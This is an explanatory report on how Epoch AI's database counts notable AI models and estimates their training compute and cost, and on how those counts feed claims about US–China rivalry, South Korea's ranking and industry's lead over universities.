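# Which countries and organizations build notable AI models: Epoch AI's counts and compute estimates

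## How a model enters Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each entry lists who built the model, when, in which country and, if it can be worked out, how much computation went into it. Claims that the United States leads China in AI, or that companies have overtaken universities, often rest on these records, usually indirectly. The main intermediary is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which takes its counts of "notable" models from Epoch AI. Stanford HAI cautions in the *AI Index Report 2026* that the dataset is curated by hand and is not a census of all AI models. The counts therefore depend on where Epoch AI looks and which models it considers notable.

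Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* traces the database to a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021. The first large result was *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the computation used to train 123 milestone systems, the earliest from the 1950s. It found that training computation had doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. The paper's success led the group to found Epoch AI. The institute is funded mostly by donors, and it also lists contract work for the AI Index and for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it counts. It makes no policy recommendations.

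Training is the stage at which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a large body of data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The capacity of a mixed stock of AI chips is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data center has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

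### From search to notability

Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated search that uses Google's search interface, and its staff add others from news coverage, company announcements, literature reviews and benchmark results. The most prominent releases should appear within days or, at worst, two weeks. Less prominent ones can take months, so any download probably undercounts models from the latest year. The database omits models that developers never reveal. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin for anything before 2010.

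A candidate then has to pass three tests. There must be reliable documentation that it exists and belongs to machine learning, it must include a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. In Epoch AI's examples from early work on neural networks, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator qualifies despite having no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical treatise on similar systems does not qualify, because it describes no trained model.

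Passing makes a model an entry. To count as notable it must also meet at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark;
- historical significance;
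- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

A benchmark is "recognized" if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can waive this requirement, as they did when they accepted the weather model GraphCast as state of the art based on a comparison with other models on a weather database. The first three criteria are thresholds that an outsider with the data could check. The rest require judgment to varying degrees, so two researchers applying them separately would not produce identical lists.

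When a developer releases a family of related models, such as one design in five sizes, Epoch AI prefers to enter the version that used the most compute. It adds others only if they are notable in their own right.

Staff then standardize the organization's name, so that "Berkeley" becomes "UC Berkeley", and use the developers' affiliations to fill in the country and the sector (industry, academia or a mixture). These fields are nearly complete, with a country given for 98% of entries. In late November 2026, only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database (38%) had a figure for training compute.

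### Four subsets

*Data on AI Models* (2025), Epoch AI's documentation for the database, divides the database into four overlapping sets. A claim that names the wrong set can be off by a large factor.

| Subset | Rule | Size, late November 2026 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Passes the three inclusion tests | 3,731 | What has Epoch AI recorded about a developer, field or period? |
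| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 | Who builds the models that attract citations, users, money or records? |
| Frontier | Among the largest by training compute at release | 138, on a top-5 cut-off | Who trains the biggest models of the moment? |
| Large-scale | More than 10^23 FLOP | 521, including possible cases | Who has trained models beyond a fixed size? |

The full set is a poor measure of anyone's output because it includes models that staff came across while studying other things, such as AI for biology. The notable and large-scale sets only partly overlap. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. A developer with many mid-sized models that few people cite or use will look strong in the large-scale set and weak in the notable set.

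The large-scale threshold is fixed, even as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI listed just over 180 large-scale models when it opened its data hub in June 2024. The frontier threshold changes with the field, so whether a model qualifies depends on when it was released. Because the frontier label is based on training compute, it doesn't necessarily identify the most capable models. Epoch AI found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

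### Working out compute and cost

In its documentation, Epoch AI uses Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, to show how it estimates compute. Epoch AI chose this example because Meta disclosed so much about it and because two independent methods can estimate the model's compute.

One method starts from the hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can perform about 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second at most, but real training runs reach only part of that, typically 30–50%, because chips wait for memory and for one another. With this share, called utilization, set at 40%:

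1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 7.7×10^23 FLOP.

The other method counts the arithmetic. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

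6 × (70×10^9 parameters) × (2×10^12 tokens) = 8.4×10^23 FLOP.

The results differ by about 9%. Epoch AI prefers the second method where the details are available, because it doesn't require guessing the utilization. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, this method counts only the active ones. The value recorded for Llama 2 appears to be 8.1×10^23 FLOP, between the two results. The entry also lists a utilization of 0.4192, which is what 8.1×10^23 FLOP implies for that many chip-hours. The utilization therefore appears to have been calculated from the compute estimate rather than measured, so it can't be used to check the total.

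Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $1,102,561, or about 64 cents per chip-hour. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which counts hardware depreciation and electricity but leaves out staff and preliminary experiments. Pricing the paper's runs at cloud rental rates instead gave costs about twice as high on average. Llama 2 therefore exceeds the $1 million threshold by about 10% under the defensible method that gives the lower cost. Llama 2 also qualifies through citations, use and historical significance, but a lesser-known model of the same size could qualify or not depending on an assumption about chip prices.

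Llama 2 would fail the cost test if it were trained today. The 1% rule replaces the $1 million rule once the most expensive run passes $100 million, which had not happened in 2023. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, based on company statements it admits are vague, and 1% of that is $4.9 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which puts 1% of GPT-4's cost well under $1 million. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and if the most expensive run keeps pace, the threshold will too. Llama 2 has kept its "training cost" label, which suggests that staff judge a model against the costs of its own time. A falling count of notable models can thus reflect a rising threshold as well as less activity, and Stanford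 HAI reports a fall for 2025.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Every record has one confidence label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. At the same probability, the factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 30 for "Speculative".

These bands are wide. The band for Llama 2 70B, which is rated "Confident", runs from 2.7×10^23 to 2.4×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Staff put it at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, relying on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Taken literally, a factor of 30 either way means GPT-4 could have used less compute than Llama 2 70B or more than Grok 4. The label is surely too coarse for GPT-4, and in a separate list of very large models Epoch AI gives the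 same estimate the milder rating "low-precision". Still, two database entries are not enough evidence to claim that one model used twice the compute of another. Trends over several orders of magnitude are much more reliable, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction.

### When developers disclose less

Both methods depend on what developers publish, and leading developers publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 on openness, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the most opaque subjects. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators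 and companies in 2025.

Where the inputs are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, staff fit a curve relating compute to score in models whose compute is known, then use the curves to estimate compute for models where it is undisclosed. To test the method, they hid known values and tried to recover them. The average error was a factor of 2.2, though for DeepSeek-V2 the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP when the true value was 1.0×10^24. Because these estimates are derived from benchmark scores, they cannot serve as evidence that compute improves those scores, and Epoch AI advises filtering them out of analyses of that relationship.

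A high benchmark score doesn't indicate a large training run for a reasoning model, because these models use extra computation while answering. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries, eight of them without a compute estimate. All eight come from OpenAI or Google, and they include o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch's staff are fairly sure that each exceeds 10^25 FLOP but cannot say by how much.

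Missing compute figures are a serious defect for the frontier subset. A model without a figure cannot be ranked, so a smaller model from a developer that discloses more can take its place in the top 5 or 10. Epoch AI still names Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, but undisclosed runs may be larger. Stanford HAI similarly says it cannot fully substantiate its own chart comparing American and Chinese training compute for recent years, because the American developers have not reported their figures.

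### Shifting rules and dated copies

The criteria above come from Epoch AI's current documentation, which sets the citation threshold at 5,000. The public FAQ sets it at 1,000, as did the *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024. The guide also had no training-cost criterion.

The cut-off for frontier models also varies. The documentation's overview and the FAQ define them as the top 10 by training compute, as did Cottier and colleagues. But the definition of the database field uses the top 5, as does Epoch AI's analysis of the length of training runs. A top-10 list will generally include smaller models and more developers, which can affect counts by country.

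Epoch AI's changelog does not resolve either conflict. In May 2026 it had three entries, the last from July 2025. None mentions citations, and the May 2025 entry notes only that staff had "clarified" the frontier criterion, without giving a number.

The counts would change even if the inclusion rules stayed fixed. Epoch AI updates the downloadable file daily, and staff keep adding old models as well as new ones. Papers also gain citations over time, so one can cross the citation threshold years after publication. Stanford HAI used a snapshot taken on February 12, 2026, and says its totals for past years may not match those in its previous edition. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, also used a fixed copy, with 2,100 models and a 1,000-citation criterion. Anyone repeating that study with the live file would start with a different set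 of models.

Anyone who publishes a figure from the database should save the file that produced it and record the download date, the subset used, and the citation threshold and frontier cut-off that applied at the time. Epoch AI's suggested citation includes an access date, but the date alone won't let readers reconstruct a file that has since changed.

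## Counting models by country

A national count depends on which subset of the database it uses, which years it covers, and which country gets credit for a model with ties to two.

Published counts differ in which models they include and which years they cover. The AI Index counts notable models, while the US government has quoted the count of large-scale ones. Some figures cover a single year, and others add up everything since a starting date. *AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026), a Euronews article, presents the AI Index's counts of notable models for 2024 alone as if they were total counts of foundation models to date: 40 for the United States, 15 for China and three for all of Europe. Epoch AI attributes 45 large-scale models to the European Union and another 42 to the United Kingdom.

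### Models with two countries

Google DeepMind, a London-based laboratory that Google owns, is the most important case for the third choice. Epoch AI tags DeepMind's models, including the Gemini family, with both the United States and the United Kingdom. In an invented list of five American models, three Chinese models and two DeepMind models, the American share is 50% if DeepMind's models count only as British and 70% if they count as American.

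| Rule for the two DeepMind models | US | China | UK | Multinational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every tagged country | 70% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Credit split equally | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Separate "multinational" class | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Country of the laboratory's headquarters | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Country of the parent company | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |

The American lead over China on the same ten models ranges from 1.7 to 2.3 times, depending on how credit is assigned. Full credit also makes the shares add up to 120%, because the ten models produce 12 credits. Dividing by the 12 credits instead of the ten models gives the United States 58%. Readers can't tell which denominator an author used unless the author states it.

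Stanford HAI says in a footnote that the AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model can count for more than one country. The published numbers don't appear to follow this rule. The AI Index lists 12 notable models from Google, including DeepMind, for 2025, but only one for the United Kingdom. For 2024, PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Europe's three models were all French. Stanford HAI therefore appears to assign most or all of DeepMind's work to the United States alone.

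Epoch AI uses different rules for its chart of large-scale models. It classes a model with developers in several countries as multinational, and it counts an international organization toward the country where it has its headquarters. Applied literally, the headquarters rule would make DeepMind's models British, which may explain why the United Kingdom has 42 large-scale models in Epoch AI's chart but almost no notable models in the AI Index. Anyone who combines the American figure from one publication with the British figure from the other could count the same models twice or leave them out.

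### Yearly counts and their revisions

These are the AI Index's counts of notable models as first published. Fudan University gives the two counts for 2023, and Communications of the ACM's *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* quotes the two for 2024 from the Index's 2025 edition.

| Year of release | US | China | US models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
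| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

Stanford HAI reports in the 2026 edition that the number of new notable models fell in 2025 in every major geographic area. The table's columns instead show American output falling and then recovering, and Chinese output doubling in a year, because their 2024 figures come from the earlier edition. For the 2025 counts of 50 American and 30 Chinese models to be declines, the 2024 counts must have risen to at least 51 and 31 by the 2026 edition. That is at least 11 more American and 16 more Chinese models than in the earlier edition.

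The same edition's chart of how developers release their models shows 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The 2024 total gives a rough upper limit for each country. If at least 31 of the 98 models were Chinese and at least 51 were American, then at most about 67 were American and at most about 47 were Chinese. These limits would be slightly higher if some models were credited to both countries. The United States thus stayed ahead in the revised figures for 2024, but its count grew by less than 70% while China's more than doubled.

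The revised ratio for 2024 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2 American models per Chinese one. The 2025 ratio of 1.7 falls inside that range, so these figures can't establish that China closed the gap between 2024 and 2025. One reason to compare first-published figures is that each edition counts the latest year after a similar delay. But Epoch AI changed its notability criteria over the period, and its coverage may have improved too. Measuring a trend would require recounting every year from one saved file, under one set of criteria.

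The figures for 2025 will probably rise as well, because Stanford HAI took its snapshot only six weeks after the end of the year. The reported fall from 98 to 95 is small enough that ordinary late additions could reverse it.

### Large-scale models in official arguments

According to Epoch AI, developers in the United States built over half of known large-scale models and developers in China built a quarter, a share that has been growing. These totals are cumulative from 2020. The table that accompanies the chart is misleading. Its last row gives 453 for the United Kingdom, while the text gives 42, apparently because each country's line is stacked on top of the previous ones for drawing. Subtracting the lines from one another doesn't recover the shares in the text, possibly because the text describes an older snapshot. Readers who need exact totals can compute them from the database.

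The White House Council of Economic Advisers uses Epoch AI's count in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which asks whether AI will separate rich countries from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and concludes that the United States ranks first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. Under performance, it reports that the United States led in 2024 with 154 of the world's 331 systems "of size about equal to GPT-3", or about half (47%). The council took Epoch AI's figures from the website Our World in Data. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President, repeats the passage almost unchanged.

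The count is a weak measure of performance. A model the size of GPT-3, which came out in 2020, still adds as much to the total as the largest model in the world. The total also never falls, so a country that led early still gets credit for its older models. The count does measure how many models of at least GPT-3's size have been built in each country, which is relevant to the Council's point about investment.

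The Council then concedes that different countries' best models are fairly close in performance. It cites a Microsoft report in which only seven countries have a model among the top 200, and the last of them, Israel, trails the United States by 11 months. A country can therefore have few large models and still have one less than a year behind the United States.

China ranks first in its own official count. According to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Yicai Global (2025) attributes the data to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and calls the models large language models. The academy's definition, whatever it is, is far broader than that of Epoch AI's large-scale class, which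 had 521 entries worldwide more than a year later.

A total like that could reflect how many companies release their own models and how many versions each releases. It doesn't show how countries rank by the quality or scale of their best work. Each government has quoted a count that its own country leads, but this total doesn't conflict with the American figure, because China could easily have 40% of all releases and a quarter of those above Epoch AI's threshold.

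### Months behind and percent behind

Epoch AI measures the gap between the best models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

To calculate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, Epoch AI first lists the models that had the highest score in their own country when they came out. It drops the first model on each list because the scores begin in January 2023 and those two were probably not the true national leaders. Then, for each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and measures the lag as the time since the leading American model last scored the same or lower. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

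The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. At the end of the data, in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months. The calculation uses each model's central score and ignores the margin of error, which can be wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, has a central score of 145.3 and a range from 139.8 to 153.2. Its central score is just below o3's 146.8, but the top of its range is above the central score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

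How models are assigned to countries also matters here. Epoch AI describes every model at the frontier since 2023 as developed in the United States, yet DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, the top-scoring model in late 2025, carries both country tags. Epoch AI notes that the lag closely resembles the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of country from that of release policy.

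The AI Index reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. Fudan University repeats the figure and adds that the lead has changed hands several times since early 2025, and that China's DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. On the ECI, China has never been less than four months behind, so the two measures differ on whether it ever caught up as well as on the size of the gap.

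Part of the difference comes from the units. A percentage gap compares scores at one moment, and its size depends on where the scale happens to start. On the ECI, Qwen3-Max is 6% below Gemini 3 Pro. The original GPT-4, released more than two and a half years before Gemini 3 Pro, is only 18% below it, so a gap of a few percent can amount to many months of progress. A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it keeps growing whenever the trailing country goes a while without a release. Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

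### South Korea's third place

On April 13, 2026, the day the AI Index came out, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced that the country ranked third in the world, with five notable models for 2025. It had ranked fourth the year before. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, saying that government support was "already producing results" and that the aim was to become one of the top three AI powers.

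The ministry also thought that five was too low and asked Stanford HAI to check again. On April 23 it announced that the count would rise to eight. DigitalToday (2026) lists the models: four from LG AI Research and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. Five of the eight came out of the government's competition to build a national foundation model. The AI Index's original count already included four LG AI Research models, so the three missing ones presumably came from the other companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that the 2024 edition listed no Korean models and the 2025 edition listed one. Both outlets, citing the ministry, described the correction as planned.

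The recheck did not change South Korea's rank, because the next countries had one model each. South Korea was third, far behind the United States with 50 models and China with 30. Its position may depend on which country gets credit for DeepMind. If the United Kingdom had received full credit for most of Google's 12 models, it would have ranked ahead of South Korea.

By August the ministry was using the notable label as a mark of success in the competition. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry called the latest models of all four remaining teams internationally recognized, partly because Epoch AI had listed them as notable. Second vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first stage. Since all four teams had the label, it could not help the ministry choose between them. The ministry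 eliminated Motif Technologies, which the judges had rated lower on usability, even though its Motif 3 had the best score of any model from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score.

On the same day, the ministry said it was considering restructuring the whole project because Korean models were so far behind the frontier. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that Motif 3 had scored 47, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The project's original goal was 95% of the performance of the world's best models, which would have required a score above 57. Ryu's statement about progress may well have been true, but the best Korean model's score was still about 75% of the top score.

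In October the government decided to add a second program. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The existing competition will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. According to Ryu, the competing companies had said that reaching the frontier would require pooled resources. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives March 2027 as the starting date.

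Even this program aims only for a model nearly as good as China's best. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), a Korean-language interview, reports Ryu's view that competing on equal terms with American companies is unrealistic. Third place in the AI Index was accurate as a count of releases, but the decision to spend 4.7 trillion won was based on a comparison of capability.

### Models the database misses

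The Korean correction is also relevant to the criticism that Epoch AI under-records models that get little attention in English. This criticism is plausible because if a developer documents a model mainly in Korean or Chinese, the model is probably less likely to appear in Epoch AI's searches or to get the citations that would make it notable.

Epoch AI describes its total for large-scale models as a count of known models, and it warns that assigning international organizations to the country of their headquarters may underestimate the contribution of countries that have produced few large models. A model can count toward the American total even if staff at an American company's laboratory abroad did much of the work.

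The revisions are better evidence of the problem than the method alone. The South Korean models missing from the first count came from some of the country's best-known technology companies. China's count for 2024 more than doubled between editions, while the American count grew by a smaller proportion. Under-recording would produce this pattern, but the late additions don't prove a language bias, because older models can also become notable as they gain citations or users. The Korean fix also has a drawback, because a recheck at one government's request improves that country's position relative to others whose omissions nobody has looked for.

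Ranks mean very little among countries with one or two notable models, because a single omission can change the order. The American lead over China is safer. China would need 21 more notable models for 2025 to overtake the United States, even if the American count didn't change. An increase of that size is possible, since additions to the 2024 counts gave China at least 16 more models. But they also gave the United States at least 11 more, and it kept its lead.

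## Counting models by type of institution and by company

The claim that companies have overtaken universities depends on classifying models by where their authors work. Epoch AI labels a model "industry" if its authors work for private companies, "academia" if they work for universities, and an industry–academia collaboration if at least 30% come from each.

A hypothetical paper with seven authors at a company and three at a university would make its model a collaboration, because exactly 30% of its authors are academics. If one of the three academics had joined the company before publication, the academic share would be 20% and the same model would be labeled industry.

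| Company authors out of ten | University authors out of ten | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0 to 2 | Industry |
| 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | Collaboration |
| 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 | Academia |

The definition doesn't specify how to count an author who holds posts in both industry and academia. According to the definition, the label is filled in automatically from the list of organizations behind the model. That list contains no author counts, so it is unclear how consistently staff apply the 30% rule.

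Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* combines the types of organization the database lists for a model into a single category, and puts any combination with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other". Its count of collaborations may therefore differ from the AI Index's.

### The shift from universities to companies

Universities released more notable models than companies until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and companies have led since. The table gives figures for the latest three years as the AI Index first published them. The 2023 counts come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and the 2023 share comes from the 2025 edition.

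| Year of release | Industry | Academia | Collaboration | Industry share of all notable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 60% |
| 2024 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 90.2% |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 91.6% |

In a single chapter, Stanford HAI reports 95 notable models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations and two from other kinds of organization. Articles about that year give the number of notable models as either 95 or 87, which is the industry count.

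The 30% rule cannot have changed which type of institution came first in any of these years. Even if every collaboration had counted as academic, companies would have led by 51 to 36 in 2023 and by 87 to 6 in 2025.

Universities can contribute to notable models even when the academic count is low. The AI Index's ranking of organizations for 2024 credits MIT and UC Berkeley with two notable models each, though the count for academia that year was zero. For 2025 it credits Tsinghua University with four and the University of Illinois with three. Those seven credits exceed the six models labeled academia or collaboration, so either the two universities shared a model or some of their work has a different label. The organization field is therefore a better basis than the sector label for counting notable models that involved a university.

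The Brookings policy paper *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that companies built 96% of the biggest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The series behind these figures measures size by number of parameters and covers only the ten biggest models, averaged over three years.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider group of about 650 notable models from Epoch AI's early data and compares each model's training compute with that of others from the same period. In the early 2010s, academic labs built about 65% of the models in the top quarter by compute. By the early 2020s their share had fallen to about 10%, and the share built by teams drawn only from companies reached 81% in 2022. The paper also charts each sector's share at compute budgets from about 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP, but it prints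 no percentages for that chart, so a figure for academia's share at a particular budget is either an estimate by eye or someone's own calculation.

The gap was widest for models that learn from large amounts of unlabeled data, as language models do. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It used less than 1% as much compute as the largest industry model.

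### How much the criteria decide

Some of industry's lead could come from how Epoch AI defines a notable model. New company models can qualify through cost or usage tests that few universities can meet, and university papers rarely get enough citations within a year. New academic models therefore have to qualify mainly through state-of-the-art results or the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

Stanford HAI gave a warning of this kind with its count of zero academic models for 2024. It said that Epoch AI had not identified any as notable, and that academic papers often take years to gain recognition. But slow citations can't explain the whole drop from 15 academic models in 2023 to none in 2024, because the 2023 count was also made soon after the year ended. The cost test and the higher citation threshold, which were not in Epoch AI's February 2024 guide, may also have contributed.

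The AI Index's count of notable models from 2016 to 2020 fell from 285 in its 2025 edition to 259 in its 2026 edition, even though Epoch AI keeps adding old models. The count for 2018 alone fell from 51 to 37. A stricter citation threshold may explain the drop, but neither edition gives a reason.

Both universities and companies lost models. UC Berkeley's total since 2014 fell from 22 to 20. Google's rose from 187 to 191, but 12 of the 191 were new models from 2025, so at least eight older ones were no longer counted. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had no net loss. Less prominent universities may have lost more, but these figures don't show that the change affected academia much more than industry.

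Several findings don't depend on the cost test or on a fixed number of citations. Besiroglu and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and excluded models that were notable only for wide use or deployment, because those criteria favor companies. They also replaced the fixed citation threshold with a relative one, the top 10% of machine learning publications from the same five years. Academia's fall from 65% to 10% already reflects both corrections.

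Stanford HAI also published a count from Ecosystem Graphs, a separate Stanford list of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Companies built 108 (72.5%) of the 149 released in 2023, and universities built 28 (18.8%). The industry share was 60% in Epoch AI's data for the same year. The higher share in Ecosystem Graphs is good evidence that Epoch AI's criteria didn't create the companies' lead, although any list of foundation models will favor companies because these models are expensive to build.

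Brookings reports that companies' share of the leading models across 20 benchmarks also rose, from 26% in 2013 to 90% in 2022. These figures include models that companies built with universities, so they overstate what companies did alone.

Despite the objection, industry therefore still leads in building large and record-setting models, but its exact share for a recent year is uncertain. The 90.2% industry share for 2024 was based on 61 models. The next edition raised that year's total to 98 but gave no new breakdown by sector.

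Companies' lead in notable models also doesn't extend to research in general. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 42 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2023, while companies produced only seven, down from 19 in 2022. Stanford HAI links the decline to companies publishing less often and disclosing less when they do. Citation counts may therefore understate companies' research, as notable-model counts understate research by universities.

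### Which company leads

For 2024, the AI Index's chart shows Google and OpenAI with seven notable models each, followed by Alibaba with six. The chapter's text gives Google six and Alibaba four. The text's total for Google since 2014 is also one lower than the chart's, so the text may reflect an earlier version of the data.

In 2025 OpenAI moved clearly ahead. The table compares the model counts with the computing capacity that five developers were using at the end of that year, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ranges are 90% intervals.

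| Company | Notable models, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 19 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google | 7 | 12 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55), Google DeepMind only |
| Alibaba | 6 | 11 | No estimate |
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Not in the top 15 | 5 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |

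Backfilling probably doesn't account for OpenAI's rise. OpenAI's total for 2014 to 2024 increased only from 36 to 40 between editions. Even if all four added models were from 2024, it would have had 11 that year, compared with 19 in 2025.

Meta's position changes most between model counts and compute estimates. It had fewer notable models in 2025 than LG AI Research, which had four, but it probably used about 1 million H100-equivalents. Alibaba came third by models but has no compute estimate because the explorer so far covers only American developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says this is largely because the organization's staff know the American industry better.

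The compute ranking is less certain than it appears from the medians. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI staff used Nvidia's sales mix to convert this into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gave a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

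These estimates also include the chips used to answer customers' requests, as well as those used to build models. Answering requests took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A developer can therefore rank high because many people use its products.

A different set of measures comes from Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, who compared companies on research published between 2010 and mid-2023. No company came first on all of them:

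- Microsoft had the most publications.
- Google had the most citations, counted over the three years after publication.
- OpenAI had the most citations per author, and the largest known training run, GPT-4.
- Google had developed the techniques that the ten largest documented language models used most often. OpenAI's techniques appeared about a third as often.

OpenAI kept its lead in citations per author after a large correction to its publication count. The publication database had attributed only 81 works to OpenAI, so the researchers identified another 82 by hand. Adding these cut OpenAI's yearly average from 163 citations per author to 96, still about twice DeepMind's 47.

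### Google with and without DeepMind

These rankings define "Google" in three ways. Cottier and colleagues separated DeepMind from Google because DeepMind had long operated with considerable independence. The AI Index counts DeepMind's models as Google's. The compute estimates cover only Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google laboratory.

Counting related organizations together or separately can change the ranking. Epoch AI's database lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organizations. Google led Alibaba by only one notable model in 2025, so if two of Google's 12 models were listed under a different Google name from the rest, a direct count from the database would move Alibaba ahead of Google into second place. In the 2023 comparison, combining Google and DeepMind would extend Google's lead in total citations but hide DeepMind's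 high rate per author, because Google is larger and has a lower rate.

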